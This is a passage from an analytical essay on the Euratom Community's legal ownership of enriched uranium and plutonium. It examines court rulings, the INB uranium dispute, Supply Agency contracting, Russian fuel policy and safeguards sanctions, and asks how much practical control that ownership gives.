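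The negotiators in Vienna had to change the convention's text so that Euratom could join. According to the European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention* (1979), the Commission proposed a clause to allow this, an informal meeting in September 1979 failed to agree on the terms, and the governments reached a compromise in October after extensive bargaining. Article 18 of the final text opened the convention to international organisations that were made up of sovereign states and had the necessary powers. Such an organisation exercises rights and fulfils responsibilities in its own name for matters within its competence, but has no vote in addition to those of its members. It must also declare which articles do not apply to it.

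The Commission's draft declaration for Euratom excluded Articles 7 to 13, which cover criminal offences, jurisdiction, prosecution and extradition, following the Court's view that criminal law remained a matter for the states. Euratom also accepted only arbitration for disputes, because it could not appear before the International Court of Justice. The Commission wanted the Community and its members to sign at the same time and later deposit their papers of approval together. The convention opened for signature in March 1980, and Euratom became a party in 1991.

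By then the convention was narrower than the draft Belgium had shown the Court. Its title no longer included the word "facilities". Most of its protection duties applied to nuclear material in international transport, and the text preserved each state's sovereign rights over domestic use, storage and transport, apart from a few express commitments. The protection duties fell on states acting under their national law, and no article gave the material's owner a role.

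The ruling secured the Community's participation in the convention, and its ownership of nuclear material was one of the arguments for including it. What the Community did as a participant depended on its other powers.

### Who decides what nobody foresaw?

Economists have their own version of the argument in paragraph 28. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started from the fact that listing every right in a contract costs too much, so somebody has to decide whatever the contract leaves out. They defined ownership as the right to make those decisions, or residual control. One of their applications was insurance. If an independent agent owns the list of customers, the insurer cannot approach those customers without the agent's consent, even in a situation that the agency contract never mentioned.

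The Court had made a similar argument eight years earlier. But Grossman and Hart defined ownership as residual control, whereas the Treaty gives title to one party and much of the residual control to another. Under Article 87, a holder may use and consume its material in any way the Treaty doesn't restrict, so the holder makes the decisions about use that the Treaty leaves open. The Community has the stronger claim to the open decisions about transfer. Decisions about a new danger to stored fuel fall somewhere in between, because storing fuel is neither consuming nor transferring it.

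A hypothetical case shows why the answer matters. A company stores separated plutonium in a building that a new type of drone has made easy to attack. Moving the plutonium to a safer site would cost the company €6 million and spare the public an expected loss of €10 million. No existing rule covers the situation.

If the company has the right to decide, it will refuse to move the plutonium unless somebody pays. The Community, acting for the public, would pay up to €10 million, and the company would accept anything above €6 million. If they split the difference, the price is €8 million and each side gains €2 million. If the Community has the right to decide and can enforce that right immediately, it orders the move and pays nothing. The public then gains €10 million and the company loses €6 million.

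The plutonium moves in both cases, but residual control determines who pays. Grossman and Hart's main point was that it also affects what people do beforehand. Suppose that for €1.5 million, the company could have bought containers that cut the cost of a later move from €6 million to €4 million. A company that expects to move the plutonium at its own expense buys them, because they save it €2 million. A company that expects to be paid does not, because splitting the difference would also lower the price from €8 million to €7 million, so it would keep only €1 million of the saving.

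Giving the Community the right also has a drawback, because it might order a move that is worth only €3 million to the public but costs the company €6 million. The company would have to pay the Community to avoid the move. A company that fears such orders also has less reason to invest in its plant, a worry West German industry would have recognised in 1957.

Now suppose the Community has the right, but the company has the plutonium and refuses to cooperate. Going to court would cost the Community €4 million and take two years. By then most of the danger would have passed, and moving the plutonium would be worth only €3 million. Enforcement would leave the public €1 million worse off, so the company knows the Community has no reason to sue. The Community therefore offers €8 million, the same as if it had no right.

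| Who may decide | Can the Community enforce an order? | How the plutonium moves | Company | Public |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| The company | It has no right to give one | The Community pays €8m | +€2m | +€2m |
| The Community | Yes, at once | By order | –€6m | +€10m |
| The Community | Only slowly and at a loss | The Community pays €8m | +€2m | +€2m |

Residual control matters when the owner can carry out a decision while that decision can still have its intended effect. The Community has no officers of its own to enforce its decisions, so even its strongest sanction, the withdrawal of material after a breach of the safeguards rules, depends on national authorities. As Mathijsen described the procedure, a national authority checks that the Commission's order is authentic, and the Commission then applies to national bodies to enforce it under national law.

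A penalty could make the threat credible without anyone seizing the plutonium. If refusal meant a 50% chance of losing €15 million, the company would expect to lose €7.5 million by refusing and €6 million by obeying, so it would obey. But the Treaty attaches its penalties to safeguards obligations, and a company that ignored an instruction based on ownership alone would not obviously face any. The Court also held that safeguards can include physical protection, so in this example the Community might not need to rely on ownership and would do better to put the order in a safeguards rule.

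Possession also gives the holder the advantage of knowing more. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A boss who knows less than a subordinate may do best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, in which case the subordinate has the real authority.

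Suppose the Community can now enforce any order immediately, but only some of the ways to secure the plutonium store work. The company's engineers know which ones do. The company prefers the plan most convenient for it, which has a 50% chance of protecting the public. Leaving the choice to the company is therefore worth €5 million to the public on average, half the €10 million that a plan certain to work would be worth.

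The Community has a 20% chance of finding out for itself which plan works. When it doesn't know, it approves the company's plan, because overruling the company blindly might make things worse. The public can expect 20% of €10 million plus 80% of €5 million, or €6 million. The right to overrule the company adds only €1 million of that. If inspections raised the Community's chance of knowing to 80%, the public could expect €9 million, and the same right would add €4 million.

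That second figure is a little generous. Aghion and Tirole also argued that subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into learning, so a closely supervised company might study its own weak points less carefully. Even so, information matters more than title in this example, and an owner doesn't get information just by holding title.

Neither theory justifies the strict claim that Community ownership is a formality. If the law gave the company the right to decide, better inspections alone would not let the Community overrule it. But the figures support Mathijsen on the point that matters to a power company. An owner that can neither see what the holder is doing nor punish a refusal has little bargaining power, even if its legal title is secure.

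### How German lawyers have used Article 86

German courts have dealt with the Community's title in disputes that had little to do with the Community's own powers. On 8 August 1978, three months before Ruling 1/78, the Federal Constitutional Court decided whether the German law for licensing fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, was constitutional. The case concerned a reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border.

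The law left the authorities some discretion, so an applicant who met every condition could still be refused a licence. This raised questions about the freedom to pursue an occupation and the guarantee of property. According to the summary in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin number 23*, the court found that the legislature could allow refusals in special and unforeseen circumstances, because nuclear law holds a special position and regulates very dangerous activities. The summary gives Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty as an example of that special position.

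Here, the Community's ownership helped a German authority turn down a German company, but it gave the Community itself no role. It served as evidence that nuclear fuel had never been an ordinary commodity, which is close to Mathijsen's political explanation for Article 86. Like the Court of Justice, the German court also considered circumstances that a legislature cannot foresee, but it left them to the national licensing authority.

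In later German commentary, Grunwald (2012) leaves ownership out of the Treaty's main functions. *Fragen für die Anhörung zu EURATOM am 21. März 2012*, written for a Bundestag hearing, lists five: research funding, radiation protection, the supply of nuclear material, safeguards, and international cooperation in those four fields. Article 2(f) of the Treaty, however, names ownership among the Community's tasks. The omission is weak evidence because the list is short, but a lawyer who believed that supply and safeguards rested on ownership would probably have mentioned it.

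German judges hearing a dispute over enriched uranium asked the Court of Justice two direct questions about the line it had declined to draw in 1978. Advocate General Poiares Maduro (2006) advised the Court in that case, *Industrias Nucleares do Brasil and Siemens*. The first question was whether anyone could acquire and transfer ordinary ownership, under the German Civil Code, of material that had become the Community's property. The second was whether the holder's "unlimited right of use and consumption" was itself a kind of property, existing alongside the rights that German law recognises.

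## Can a company or a lender own the same uranium?

When Euratom began work, its members were counting on enriched uranium from the United States. American law at the time made all enriched uranium the property of the US government, whose policy was to lease it to users. A lease works only if the lessor remains the owner, but Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty makes enriched uranium the Community's property once someone imports it. Under their own laws, the US government and the Community would both have owned the leased uranium.

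### Leasing fuel from abroad

Mathijsen recalled in 1961 that the first reading of Article 86 ruled out leasing, which would have forced the Community to buy. Buying cost more than leasing at the time, and he thought the drafters could not have intended that result. He resolved this by treating the Community's ownership as administrative, so that a third party could own the same material in the ordinary sense.

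The argument from cost is fairly weak, since treaties often have expensive consequences that nobody intended. Mathijsen has stronger support in the fact that the Community and the United States had already agreed on his conclusion. André Bouquet, a Supply Agency official giving his personal views, described the arrangement in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 68* (2001). An additional cooperation agreement of June 1960 confirmed that the US government could lease material to European users and keep ownership of it without violating the Euratom Treaty. The Community could still enforce its own rights under Chapter 8, without prejudice to the American ones. The Supply Agency concluded the leases as supply contracts, and its director-general said in 1974 that the arrangement had caused no practical problems.

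This agreement shows that the Community would accept a second owner, and even defer to it, when the Community needed the fuel, though an agreement with one supplier does not settle what Article 86 means. A lessor was also in a stronger position than the Community, because the lease entitled it to rent and to the return of its property.

Returning leased fuel could still raise problems under Euratom's rules. According to Bouquet, exports need the Commission's authorisation only if the material was produced in the Community. Unused American uranium could therefore be returned to the United States without it. But spent fuel contains plutonium formed in a European reactor, which counts as Community production, so the same uranium might need authorisation after a few years of use. Bouquet thought these questions could come up again, because a new Russian law allowed imports of foreign spent fuel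 and Russian suppliers might lease fuel to Western users and take it back.

### The Brazilian uranium

In 2006 the Court of Justice had a chance to rule on who can own uranium, in a dispute about material that had been stored in Germany for years. Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), which was responsible for securing fuel for Brazil's nuclear power stations, had a long-standing contract with the enrichment company Urenco. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Urenco delivered the enriched uranium in 1984. INB paid the German company Siemens to store it, first at Hanau and later at Lingen.

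In 1993, INB decided to earn money from the stock by supplying it to American power stations through a Swiss trader, Nuexco Exchange. The buyer would become the owner of the uranium, pay INB a royalty for using it, and return a similar batch later. In 1992, Nuexco's American sister company in Denver had made its own supply-and-return deal with Texas Utilities, which ran a nuclear power station.

Nuexco Exchange had also given the Swiss bank UBS a claim over its goods and the revenue from them. The European Court of Justice's notice of the case describes a loan secured by a pledge on the uranium. A pledge lets a lender sell the borrower's property if the borrower doesn't repay. The Denver company went bankrupt in 1995, and bankruptcy proceedings against Nuexco Exchange began a little over a year later. INB, UBS and Texas Utilities all claimed to own the uranium.

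INB agreed to give up ownership of its uranium in return for a promise of similar uranium later. The trade press called the deal a lease, but under the American leases of the 1960s the US government still owned what it leased. The difference matters if the borrower goes bankrupt, because a lender that has given up ownership has only a claim against the borrower for breaking its promise.

Suppose the uranium was worth $30 million and the bankrupt company could pay its ordinary creditors ten cents on the dollar. INB would get the uranium back if it was still the owner, but only about $3 million if it was an ordinary creditor.

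INB lost in the regional court in Osnabrück. On appeal to the higher regional court in Oldenburg, it argued that ownership had never passed to Nuexco because the uranium had been enriched in the EU and the Euratom rules applied. This argument relied on INB's own failure to follow the rules. As Nuclear Engineering International later reported it, INB had not asked the Commission whether the uranium could leave the EU, so the uranium had stayed under Community control and ownership.

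If Nuexco never became the owner, it had nothing to pledge to UBS, which would help INB. But the argument could also weaken INB's own claim, because Article 86 would make the Community the owner, and INB would need some other right to get the uranium back.

Bouquet had pointed out five years earlier that the Treaty also does not say whether a supply contract that bypasses the Agency is void or still binds the parties. He thought the answer probably depended on which national contract law applied. Proving a breach of the Euratom rules would therefore not have been enough to undo the transfer to Nuexco.

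### What the German judges asked

The Oldenburg court sent the Court of Justice in Luxembourg eleven questions, which accompany the opinion of Advocate General Poiares Maduro. Some concerned the missing formalities, such as whether a contract was invalid without the Commission's prior consent and whether the Commission could consent later. Questions 7 and 9 concerned ownership.

Article 86 covers special fissile material that is produced or imported, and Question 7 was whether enriching uranium counts as production. INB's uranium became special fissile material when it was enriched in a European plant, so nobody had imported it in that form. Article 86 therefore seemed to cover it only if enrichment was production.

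Question 9 was whether, assuming the Community owned the uranium, someone else could still have ordinary ownership of it under section 903 of the German Civil Code, which lets an owner deal with a thing as he wishes and exclude everyone else. The second part of the question was whether the holder's right under Article 87 was itself a kind of property. German law recognises a closed list of property rights, so a court could not invent one to fit the Treaty.

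Legal scholars had been arguing about this since the 1950s. Bouquet reports six interpretations collected by the Dutch author Domsdorf, three of which would have produced noticeably different results in the Brazilian case. The last two columns of the table apply these views to INB, which the scholars were not writing about.

| What the Community's "ownership" is | Could Nuexco have full German ownership? | What could it pledge to UBS? |
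|---|---|---|
| A mistaken name for a set of public powers (Ballerstedt, Böhm, Knappmann) | Yes | The uranium itself |
| Essentially private ownership, with some special features (Haedrich, Pelzer) | No | At most the right of use and consumption |
| Something like a feudal lord's ownership, with the user as vassal (Feenstra) | No, because ownership is split | The vassal's share |

UBS could do well on any of these views. The right of use and consumption carries almost all the uranium's economic value, so a bank would value a pledge on that right nearly as much as one on the uranium itself. INB's best hope was for the Court to hold that Community material could have no ordinary owner and that the Article 87 right was not property either. Nuexco would then have had nothing to pledge under property law. INB wouldn't have had a property right either, but it might have argued that all the parties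 should be returned to their positions before the deal.

A ruling that the right under Article 87 was not property would have worried far more companies than the three fighting over this uranium, because every European power company holds its fuel under that article. Banks would have doubted whether fuel could secure a loan, and buyers would have been unsure what they were paying for.

### Five answers, none about ownership

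Poiares Maduro advised the Court in April 2006 and called the issues "delicate and important", according to Nuclear Engineering International. He concluded that storing uranium in the EU, or doing business with an EU enricher, did not make a foreign company an EU operator under the Treaty. The Court largely agreed. Times Higher Education reprinted the five answers it gave on 12 September 2006:

| Subject | The Court's answer |
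|---|---|
| Enrichment (question 1) | It counts as "processing, conversion or shaping" under Article 75. |
| Contracts with an EU enricher or store (question 2) | They do not make a foreign company an undertaking active in the Community. |
| Uranium returned after enrichment (question 3) | It need only match the uranium supplied in quality and quantity, even if the enricher became the owner of the original material and has to transfer ownership of the enriched uranium back. |
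| Trading in enriched uranium stored in the EU (question 10) | This does not make a foreign company an undertaking active in the Community either. |
| The Commission's prior consent under Article 73 (question 11) | The article does not apply to agreements on stored enriched uranium if all the parties come from outside the Community. |

The third answer fits how enrichment plants work. If Brazilian and Japanese customers each send 100 tonnes of natural uranium to the same plant, the operator can feed both lots into the same centrifuges. Nobody could later tell which atoms came from which customer. A rule requiring the plant to return the same atoms would have excluded most ordinary enrichment contracts from Article 75.

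None of the five answers deals with Articles 86 or 87, probably because of the Article 75 exception for foreign customers' uranium. Once the Court had held that enrichment was processing, INB's uranium appeared to fall under that exception. In that case the Community did not own the uranium, so Question 9, on whether someone else could own it too, had become hypothetical and the Court did not need to decide it.

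The exception also defeated INB's main argument. If the Community had never owned the uranium, its ownership could not have blocked the transfer to Nuexco. According to the magazine's later report, the ruling was probably bad news for INB in the German proceedings.

The five answers do not cover question 4, which was whether a company loses the Article 75 exception if it fails to notify the Supply Agency of the processing contract. A party in a later case could therefore still argue that the Community's ownership applies because the company did not notify the Agency.

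According to Grunwald's *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* (2010), the INB judgment ended a decades-long debate between the Commission and France over enrichment. The Commission and the Supply Agency regarded enrichment for foreign customers as production, because the plant in the Community added the decisive value. That classification would have brought the contracts under the Agency's full supply monopoly. France regarded enrichment as processing, in which case the parties would only have had to give notice of the contracts. The Commission intervened in the INB case and argued unsuccessfully that all enrichment contracts should pass through the Agency (Agence Europe, 2006).

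Question 7 also matters for companies in the EU. Suppose a German power company imports natural uranium and has it enriched at a plant in the EU. The uranium was not enriched when it was imported, so the Community owns the enriched uranium only if enrichment counts as production. The usual account, in which the Community's title arises inside the enrichment machinery, depends on treating enrichment as production.

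The Court's first answer, which classed enrichment as processing, need not undermine that account, because an operation can be processing under Article 75 and production under Article 86. Article 75 lifts the Community's ownership only where the customer is foreign, which suggests that the drafters expected the Community to still own uranium processed for European customers. The Supply Agency's practice supports the same reading. Bouquet wrote that uranium enriched in the Community counts as Community production for export purposes. The Community probably does have title to enriched uranium made in Europe for European power companies, but the Court did not confirm this when it had the chance.

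Bouquet was also unsure when smuggled uranium counts as "imported". He thought it might not count until a judge had ruled on it, in which case the Community would come to own it later than a literal reading of Article 86 suggests.

### What a fuel contract means by "title"

Fuel contracts are usually confidential, but officials' descriptions of them show what companies mean when they sell "title" to uranium in the EU. Bouquet explained that a supplier can transfer title to a foreign customer before the Commission authorises the export, as long as the uranium stays in the Community until then. This can't be literally true of enriched uranium produced in the Community, because the supplier doesn't own it.

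Bouquet writes that the economic rights and burdens that go with the material, which he calls the "title" in common language, belong to whoever has the right of use and consumption. A contract that transfers title to Community-owned uranium must therefore be transferring these rights and burdens.

Suppose a Dutch company sells enriched uranium from its own stock to a Korean power company. Title passes under the contract in March, and in June the Commission refuses to authorise the export. The Korean company has owned the uranium in the commercial sense since March, so it bears any fall in the price. It can look for a European buyer, but it cannot take the uranium home. The Community's legal title does not prevent the March transfer, and the Commission refuses the export under the export rules in the supply chapter.

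A contract could define "title" as the rights that the Euratom Treaty allows a holder to have. Without that definition, the parties depend on a court reading the word the same way. The Court's third answer to the Oldenburg judges shows that it accepted enrichers and customers transferring title to enriched uranium to each other, but none of that uranium was Community property because of the Article 75 exception.

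Company accounts follow the contracts. Bouquet noted that the holder lists the fuel as an asset and bears the cost of the waste. The Special Fissile Materials Financial Account, which was supposed to show the Community's side, has never existed. The Commission told the European Parliament in 1988 that Articles 88 and 89 had never been implemented because of decisions taken when the Supply Agency was being set up. Bouquet explained that the Community's balance would always have been zero, and that invoices and ordinary business accounts already recorded what suppliers and users owed each other. He knew of no complaints about the account's absence.

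A bank that lends against fuel has more reason than a power company to worry about Article 86. In Domsdorf's view, the Community's ownership may prevent creditors from seizing the material, or let them seize only the right to use and consume it. If a bankrupt power company has pledged fuel worth €40 million and the pledge covers only that right, the bank still gets something worth close to €40 million. The Community doesn't compete with the bank for the money, because Article 89 keeps it from making a gain.

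The bank needs a buyer because it has no reactor. If the buyer is another European power company, the Supply Agency has to conclude the contract, and the Agency can refuse or attach conditions. The bank would face the same requirement if the pledge covered natural uranium, which the Community does not own.

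## Which powers does Euratom use when it controls nuclear fuel?

The Community does not own natural uranium, so a power that covers both natural and enriched uranium cannot depend on ownership. The table applies this test to the main powers in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*.

| Power | Articles | Does it also cover natural uranium? |
|---|---|---|
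| First claim on material produced in the Community | 52, 57 | Yes |
| Exclusive right to conclude supply contracts | 52, 64 | Yes |
| Control of exports of material produced in the Community | 59, 62 | Yes, but the rules for special fissile materials are stricter |
| Requiring records and accounts | 79 | Yes |
| Inspecting sites | 81 | Yes |
| Requiring the deposit of excess material | 80 | No |
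| Sanctions, up to the withdrawal of material | 83 | Yes |
| Reclaiming material as its owner | 86 | No |

A power with a "no" in the last column doesn't necessarily depend on ownership. The drafters may have limited both the power and Euratom's ownership to special fissile materials because these are the closest to use in a bomb. The deposit rule is probably an example. Under its statute, which governments approved in 1956, the International Atomic Energy Agency has a very similar power over excess material in projects under its safeguards, without having to own the material first. It has a similar duty to return the material on request.

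If the Council could and did delete Article 86, the Supply Agency would still have its first claim, or right of option. The option would then give it full ownership of enriched uranium, as it already does for natural uranium, instead of only a right to use it.

### How the Supply Agency concludes a contract

The drafters expected nuclear material to be scarce and designed the Agency to share it out. Under Article 60, users tell the Agency how much they need, for what purpose, when and at what price, and producers tell it what they can offer. If the Agency cannot fill every order, it normally divides the supply in proportion to the orders. For example, if a producer offers 800 tonnes and two power companies order 600 and 400, they would get 480 and 320.

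By 1960 producers instead had a surplus of practically everything, and Mathijsen described the simpler system that the Commission set up in response. The Agency published general conditions, and buyers and sellers then negotiated directly and sent it their contracts. If it did not object within eight days, the contract counted as "concluded by the Agency". The Agency formally had a monopoly, but in practice it received copies of contracts that others had negotiated and could veto them. Mathijsen thought this gave it all the information it needed about prices and the state of the market.

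Brush, a lawyer at the US Atomic Energy Commission, noted in the article *Permanence of Powers* that the relaxation let users inside the Community contract directly with each other, but the Agency kept its exclusive right over contracts with outsiders.

Today the Euratom Supply Agency co-signs supply contracts. The statistics in its *Market observatory* date each contract from the day the Agency signs it. The Agency processed 266 contracts, amendments and notifications in 2025, compared with 259 in 2024. EU power companies bought 14,678 tonnes of natural uranium that year, in 147 deliveries, and none of it became Community property on arrival.

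Article 61 requires the Agency to meet all orders unless there are "legal or material obstacles", so it cannot refuse a contract merely because it dislikes it. A company that disagrees with the Agency can go to the Commission, which has one month to decide. If the Agency can't deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, the Commission can let users buy directly from abroad for a year, though the Commission can still object to individual contracts.

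Article 65 lets the Agency choose which country imported material comes from, as long as the user gets terms at least as good as those in its order. In 2025, EU power companies paid an average of about €131 per kilogram for uranium under multiannual contracts. Suppose a company orders 100 tonnes of Kazakh uranium at that price and the Agency would prefer it to buy Canadian uranium at €151. The switch would cost the company an extra €2 million, so the Agency cannot impose it under Article 65 unless somebody else pays the difference.

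The Agency may still be able to refuse the Kazakh contract. In the 1990s, it was trying to limit European dependence on cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union. It agreed to a contract between the German company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems and British Nuclear Fuels only on condition that the uranium came from elsewhere. The German company sued and lost, first in 1997 and again on appeal in 1999. This is about as direct as the Agency's control gets, and it didn't depend on ownership, because the contract was for natural uranium, which the Community does not own.

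The Agency has much less say over how much fuel companies keep in reserve, which an ordinary owner would decide for itself. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) recommends that companies hold enough for several reloads and suggests exploring ways to coordinate stocks across the EU. Companies have chosen to stockpile since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and at the end of 2025 they had enough for more than three reloads on average. The Treaty does allow the Agency to build up commercial stocks and the Commission to order emergency ones, but national governments, through the Council, have to approve the financing for emergency stocks.

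### France's direct contracts

Under Article 76, the Council could confirm the whole supply chapter seven years after the Treaty took effect on 1 January 1958. If it did not, the Treaty required "new provisions". The Commission proposed amendments in November 1964, but the Council neither adopted them nor confirmed the old text.

France concluded that the chapter had lapsed. According to Brush, the French atomic energy commission (CEA) told French state bodies and private companies that the chapter and the Agency no longer had any authority over them. It then signed several contracts directly with overseas suppliers. From 1965, France also stopped informing the Agency about its dealings in enriched uranium and plutonium, according to the abstract of the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (1971, Case 7/71).

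The Commission objected in 1969, issued a formal opinion in 1970 giving France 45 days to comply, and then took France to court. Brush thought the wording of the clause did not settle the matter. The Court's Advocate General had pointed out that the German and Dutch versions clearly ruled out a lapse, while the French and Italian versions were less clear.

The Court therefore looked at what the governments had agreed to create, a Community of unlimited duration with permanent institutions and real powers transferred from the Member States. Those powers could return to the Member States only under an express provision of the Treaty, and the Court would not infer their return from the Council's failure to act. The old chapter would stay in force until the Council decided otherwise, and France had broken it.

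France's behaviour between 1965 and 1971 is the nearest thing to a test of legal title without the supply chapter. The seven-year clause applied only to that chapter, so even on France's reading the Community still owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium that the CEA imported for civil use. That ownership did not stop the CEA from buying what it wanted from any supplier it chose, or make France report the purchases.

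If France had won, the Commission could have tried arguing that the material had not "properly come into" French possession, which Article 87 makes a condition of the right of use. But the obvious way to show this would have been to point to a breach of the supply rules, and those rules would no longer have been in force. Brush describes a similar arrangement in the United States in 1958, when the government had title to all special nuclear material but private parties were free to make supply agreements among themselves.

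The seven-year clause is still in the Treaty. In 1971 the Court described the supply chapter as "merely preserved temporarily", and the Agency has continued to operate on that basis.

### Russian uranium

The Commission has also looked to the supply chapter for a way to end purchases of Russian nuclear fuel. In 2025, Russia provided 16% of the natural uranium delivered to EU power companies, 24% of the conversion services and 23% of the enrichment. These quantities all rose from 2024, by about 7%, 9% and 12% respectively. France bought 39% of its imported enriched uranium from Russia in 2025, according to Abnett and Crellin, in *EU's uncertain stance on Russian nuclear fuel holds back investments*, a Reuters report from August 2026.

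In May 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap for ending Russian energy imports, with two main measures against Russian uranium. Trade measures would make Russian enriched uranium less attractive to buy, and from a certain date the Agency would stop approving new or extended contracts with Russian suppliers for uranium, enriched uranium and other nuclear materials. Deliveries under existing contracts would continue. For the restriction on contracts, the roadmap cites Article 52, which sets up the Agency and its exclusive right, and Article 197, which defines the materials.

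The Commission promised to present both measures the following month but put them off. Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, said gas came first and the measures would come later, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In November 2025 the Commission set the early 2030s as the latest date for ending the dependence, according to Europe.Table's *Russian uranium* (2025). Jørgensen told members of the European Parliament in June 2026 that a regulation on the nuclear sector would follow by the end of the year (Agence Europe, *Dan Jørgensen announces ‘REPowerEU’ regulation for nuclear sector by end of year*, 2026).

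It had not appeared by August, when EU officials told Abnett and Crellin that there was little political appetite for a ban and that they expected Slovakia, Hungary and France to oppose one. In early December a Commission spokesperson said only that the work was continuing, according to *СМИ* (Куницына, 2026), an item on a Russian state news site.

The Lippe-Ems case suggests that the Agency could already refuse some Russian contracts on its own, on the ground that a company was becoming too dependent. The Commission may prefer legislation because case-by-case refusals expose it to lawsuits and make it hard for investors to plan. The roadmap cites predictability for investors as one reason for the restriction. Urenco's chief executive complained to Reuters that it was hard to decide on new enrichment plants while Russian oversupply could "easily come back".

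The European Commission wants companies to stop buying Russian-enriched uranium, but the Community's ownership can't prevent these purchases because it begins only when the uranium enters the EU. Russian plants enriched 336 tonnes of the uranium delivered to EU power companies in 2025. Any of it that entered the EU automatically became Community property on import, and Article 86 gives the Community no way to refuse ownership. A company that bought the uranium under a contract signed by the Agency has obtained it properly and may then use it as fuel.

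Companies have meanwhile used contracts to reduce their dependence on what was once the only supplier of fuel for VVERs, a Russian-designed type of reactor. By the end of 2025, every EU operator of a VVER had signed up an alternative supplier, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. The Commission and the Agency had pressed for this and monitored progress, but nobody had to order it.

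### Declarations, balances and inspections

Euratom's supply powers determine who gets fuel and from where, while its safeguards cover what happens to the fuel afterwards. Mathijsen dates the start of the safeguards system to June 1959, when installations began to report their stocks and movements of material every month. The first inspections followed in early 1960. The Commission sets out the detailed duties in a regulation that the Council approves. The British energy secretary cited the 1976 version, Regulation 3227/76, in Parliament after Ruling 1/78 (Hansard (1979)). A 2005 regulation replaced it, and the regulation in force since July 2025 replaced that one.

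Anyone who sets up a plant that produces, separates or uses nuclear material must first declare the plant's basic technical characteristics, so that the Commission knows where material can enter, leave or build up. The operator then records every movement of material. From time to time, it also measures the material on site and compares the result with the records.

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 50,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 120,000 and ships 118,000. According to its books, it should have 52,000 kilograms left, but it measures 51,970. The 30-kilogram difference is called "material unaccounted for", and its significance depends on how accurately the factory can measure. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 40 kilograms, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 45% of the time even if no uranium were missing. If the standard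 deviation is only 10 kilograms, such a gap would appear by chance about once in 370 such checks, and inspectors would have good reason to start opening containers.

This calculation doesn't depend on who owns the uranium, and the Community probably doesn't own most of the material under safeguards. The Euratom Supply Agency reports that safeguards covered 99.94% of more than 539,000 tonnes of civil nuclear material in the EU in 2024. Power companies loaded 1,795 tonnes of fresh fuel in 2025, and fifty years of loading at twice that rate would total only about 180,000 tonnes. Enrichment plants and fuel factories also hold some enriched uranium, but most of the 539,000 tonnes must be natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, which the Community does not own.

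Euratom's inspectors can get access much faster than an ordinary owner could, such as a leasing company that wants to inspect its car in a customer's locked garage. Article 81 gives them access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. If somebody refuses to let them in, the Commission applies for an order to the President of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. Where waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in.

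The Commission can also control equipment that the Community does not own. Under Article 78 it must approve the techniques used for the chemical processing of irradiated material, as far as safeguards require. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from spent fuel, and the layout of the pipes and tanks affects how accurately anyone can measure it. The plant belongs to its operator under national law, yet the operator needs approval for part of how it works. (An owner of the plutonium alone would have no obvious right to an opinion about the pipes.)

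In 1957, supporters of Community ownership had argued that it might persuade the Americans to let Euratom's checks replace their own. Euratom's safeguards also helped it secure this concession. By 1961, Mathijsen could report that the United States, Britain and Canada had all made an exception to their usual policy and accepted Euratom's checks in place of their own for the material and equipment they supplied. They formally recognised the control system rather than Community ownership. Ownership may have made the system look more serious to the Americans, whose own government owned its enriched uranium, but Canada, which mainly had natural uranium to sell, accepted the same arrangement.

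Under Article 77, the Commission's safeguards include checking that users keep the promises the Community has made to foreign suppliers. If a supplier country allows its uranium to be used only for peaceful purposes, that condition stays attached to the uranium in the European accounts, whether or not it is enriched.

### From a warning to the withdrawal of material

When an inspector reports a breach, the Commission can direct the Member State concerned to end it by a deadline and, if the state doesn't, go straight to the Court of Justice. It can also punish the company itself. Article 83 lists four sanctions in order of severity:

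- a warning
- the withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance
- up to four months under the administration of a person or board chosen jointly by the Commission and the Member State
- the partial or total withdrawal of nuclear material.

The last of these sanctions, withdrawal, looks most like something an owner would do, but it applies to "source materials or special fissile materials". The Commission can therefore take away natural uranium that the company owns outright, and it needs the same formal decision to take away enriched uranium that the Community owns. Withdrawal is not an exercise of ownership, because the Community does not own the natural uranium and would hardly need a list of sanctions to take back its own enriched uranium.

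Ownership could still make a withdrawal easier to defend. Constitutions and human rights law generally protect property, so a company that loses natural uranium can complain that a public body has taken its property, while a company that loses enriched uranium never had title to it. However, the right to use the enriched uranium is worth nearly as much as the fuel itself, and a court might protect that right too. Article 83 requires a legal procedure to protect interests harmed by a sanction, whichever kind of material is involved. An appeal normally suspends the sanction, although the Court can order immediate enforcement.

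The best-known use of Article 83 involved Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company that made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany. In 1990 it shipped low-enriched uranium to the United States by mistake, so its safeguards reports did not show the export. The Commission found a breach of the safeguards rules and placed the company under administration, the third sanction listed in Article 83. The company asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision (Case C-308/90), but the Court dismissed the action in January 1993.

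Administration is a drastic remedy, since it puts outsiders in charge of a private business, and it doesn't depend on title to the uranium. The owner of goods in a badly run warehouse can normally demand them back and perhaps sue for damages, but can't install a new manager. The Commission could do so because the company had broken duties under the safeguards chapter, and it would have had the same power if the lost shipment had been natural uranium.

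The Article 83 sanctions cover only the safeguards chapter, and companies face weaker consequences for breaching other parts of the Treaty. If a company buys uranium without going through the Agency but reports it correctly to the inspectors, the Commission has to ask the Member State under Article 145 to penalise the company under national law. If the state does nothing, the Commission can ask the Court to establish that the company broke the rules, but Article 145 provides no European penalty. The same article would presumably apply to a company that defied only the Community's rights as owner of the fuel, provided the Commission could show that the company had infringed the Treaty at all.

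### Acting as owner

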